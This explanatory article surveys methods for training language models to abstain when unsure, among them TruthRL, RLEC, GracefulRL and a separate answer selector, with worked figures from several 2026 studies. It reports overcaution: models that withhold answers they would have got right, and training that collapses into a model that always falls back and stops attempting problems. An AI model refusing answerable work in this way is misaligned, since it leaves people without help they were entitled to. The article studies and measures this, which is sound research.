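On hard questions, the Log-1 model gave 11 right answers and about 23 wrong ones per 100. The model trained for correctness gave 21 right and 73 wrong. Anyone who minds errors as much as they value right answers would prefer the Log-1 model. Abstaining is arguably the correct response when the necessary texts are missing, although it counts as wrong under this grading. However, nobody chose Log-1's 65% threshold, and on a harder dataset the same reward can produce a model that answers nothing.

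### One model for several thresholds

A more direct method is to give abstention its own reward. TruthRL gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. A tutor for children and a tool for checking drug doses need different thresholds, and with a fixed penalty for wrong answers, each would need its own model.

A model could instead read the threshold from the prompt. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, explain why an earlier attempt at this failed. That attempt varied $t$ during training and used rewards of 1, 0 and $-t/(1-t)$, but the model behaved the same whatever threshold it was given.

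They attribute this to GRPO, a common training algorithm. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of eight answers are wrong and four are abstentions. A wrong answer earns −1 at $t = 0.5$ and −9 at $t = 0.9$. Subtracting the average changes these rewards to −0.5 and −4.5, and dividing by the standard deviation makes both −1, so the training signal is the same at either threshold. The size of the penalty affects the signal only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together, and these were rare. The same normalisation weakens a fixed penalty, so raising $\lambda$ may have less effect under GRPO than the formula suggests.

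Their method, RLEC, removes the division. Penalties at high thresholds then become large enough to destabilise training, so RLEC multiplies all the rewards by $(1-t)^b$ and raises $b$ gradually from 0 to 1. At $t = 0.9$, the rewards shrink from 1, 0 and −9 to 0.1, 0 and −0.9 as $b$ reaches 1, but the threshold stays the same.

He et al. trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 mathematics and HotpotQA questions and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the requested threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Changing the threshold had hardly any effect on TruthRL or the earlier method.

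The model therefore responds to the request but doesn't fulfil it, since 81% is short of 90%. If the averages are treated as one set of questions, it gave about 41 right and 10 wrong answers per 100 questions at the highest threshold. Each wrong answer loses nine points, so it would have scored better by always abstaining. Of the 30 extra abstentions per 100 questions, about 14 replaced right answers and 16 replaced wrong ones. Withholding right answers isn't necessarily over-refusal at this threshold, because a model that is 80% likely to be right is supposed to abstain. But wrong answers made up 32% of its answers at the lowest threshold and just over half of the answers it then withheld, so its choice of which to withhold was better than random but far from precise.

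The benchmarks include science and general-knowledge questions as well as mathematics, so some differ considerably from the training data. An average over all eight may not show that the threshold has no effect on the model's behaviour in a particular subject.

### When a model learns only to abstain

Rewards with the right threshold can still produce a model that always abstains. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens with rewards of 1 for success, $t$ for a safe fallback and 0 for an error.

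At the start of training, a model may solve only 10% of the problems that it could eventually learn to solve. With $t = 0.4$, falling back earns a higher expected reward on all of them, so the model stops attempting them and never improves. Once it falls back 99.9% of the time, fewer than 1% of groups of eight samples contain an attempt, and a group of identical outcomes gives no training signal. In a maze task, standard training led the model to always fall back at every tested $t$ of 0.3 or more, and to stop using the fallback at $t = 0.1$.

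Their method, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity for each problem:

$$(1-t)\log p_S + t\log(1-p_E),$$

where $p_S$ is the probability of success and $p_E$ that of error. The first logarithm falls without limit as success becomes rare, which keeps pushing the model to try.

This also changes the best policy. Suppose a model attempts a problem a share $a$ of the time and succeeds with probability $q$ when it does. Then $p_S = aq$ and $p_E = a(1-q)$, and setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives $a = (1-t)/(1-q)$. When $q$ is at least $t$, the formula gives 1 or more, so the model should always try. With $t = 0.8$ and $q = 0.1$, it should still try 22% of the time, whereas under the ordinary reward it should never try. In practice, a group of samples with no successes only trains the model to make fewer errors, so the model may abstain more than the formula implies.

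For mathematics, Arora and colleagues trained one model at five levels of caution, described in words in the prompt. On problems from AIME, a school competition, the most cautious level had an error rate of 8.9%, compared with 79.1% for ordinary training. It solved only 3.1 percentage points fewer problems, which is very little over-refusal. If the ordinary model attempted everything, it solved about 21% of the problems, while the cautious one solved 18% and abstained on 73%, so about two-thirds of its attempts were right. That is below the 80% expected at $t = 0.8$, though the objective is designed to allow some attempts that are unlikely to be right.

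One group reports that its method had more successes and a lower error rate than RLCR with a threshold applied to its stated confidence. He et al. found that RLEC and RLCR were about equally well calibrated with a 4-billion-parameter model, but RLEC was better calibrated with a 30-billion-parameter one. Both comparisons come from groups proposing a competing method.

### Leaving the decision to a separate selector

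Training one model both to answer and to judge its answers may be unnecessary. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared trained abstention with a selector that decides whether to show answers from an unchanged Qwen3-14B. They used three random seeds and tested thresholds of 65% and 85%, neither of which was used in the reinforcement learning.

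1. The original model gave four answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions, which made 8,000 examples.
2. A copy of the model with a small set of added weights learned to predict from the question and answer whether the answer was right.
3. They calibrated its predictions on 500 further questions.
4. In use, the system shows an answer only if the predicted probability is above the threshold.

The baseline used the original model's judgement of whether its own answer was true, calibrated on the same 500 questions. On new questions from TriviaQA, the dataset used for training, the baseline answered 20.2% of questions and was wrong on 23.0% of those. The selector answered 30.9% and was wrong on 14.5%. Per 100 questions, the selector gave about 26 right answers and the baseline about 16, while both gave between four and five wrong answers, so the baseline's extra abstentions were over-refusal.

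In their reinforcement-learning experiments, Terven and colleagues tried larger groups of samples, several thresholds for each question and a penalty that varied with the requested threshold, but none gave a consistent gain. Each run used only 504 questions, compared with 2,000 for the selector and 30,000 for RLEC. The study therefore shows that a selector is a good choice on a small budget, but leaves open whether trained abstention would work on a large one.

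The selector did less well on NQ-Open, a different collection of short factual questions. It still beat the baseline, but its average score was negative, so always abstaining, which scores zero, would have been better. The score at a threshold $t$ is the share of questions answered times the amount by which accuracy on them exceeds $t$, so a negative average means that accuracy was below at least one of the two thresholds. The grading may explain part of the shortfall, because it required an exact match with a listed answer and can reject correct answers that are worded differently. A human check of some of the grades supported the TriviaQA result.

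Both datasets contain short factual questions, so the change of subject was mild. The selector still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities, calibrated on TriviaQA, were too high for NQ-Open. A few hundred labelled questions from NQ-Open might correct that, because calibration adjusts only two numbers. Terven and colleagues deliberately left those numbers unchanged.

### Telling caution from over-refusal

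An abstention rate alone can't show whether a model abstains on the right questions. Suppose two models each abstain on 40 of 100 questions. If the first would have answered 4 of those 40 correctly and the second 30, only the first abstains mostly on questions it would have got wrong.

It is easy to check whether a selector withholds the right answers, because the model has already produced them and they can be graded. For a model trained to abstain, the developer can ask the same questions again with an instruction to answer regardless, or use the version from before the abstention training. The withheld answers should be correct less often than the threshold, and the answers given should be correct more often. Comparing these two rates for each subject, including subjects left out of training, shows whether the behaviour extends to subjects the model wasn't trained on.

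The test questions should also distinguish between reasons for declining to answer. Terven and colleagues point to AbstentionBench, a benchmark that includes questions with missing information or false premises. More knowledge would not make these questions answerable as written, so the model should say what is missing or mistaken rather than reply "I don't know". A model that has learned to abstain on obscure trivia may still answer a question about the third moon of Mars, which has only two moons.
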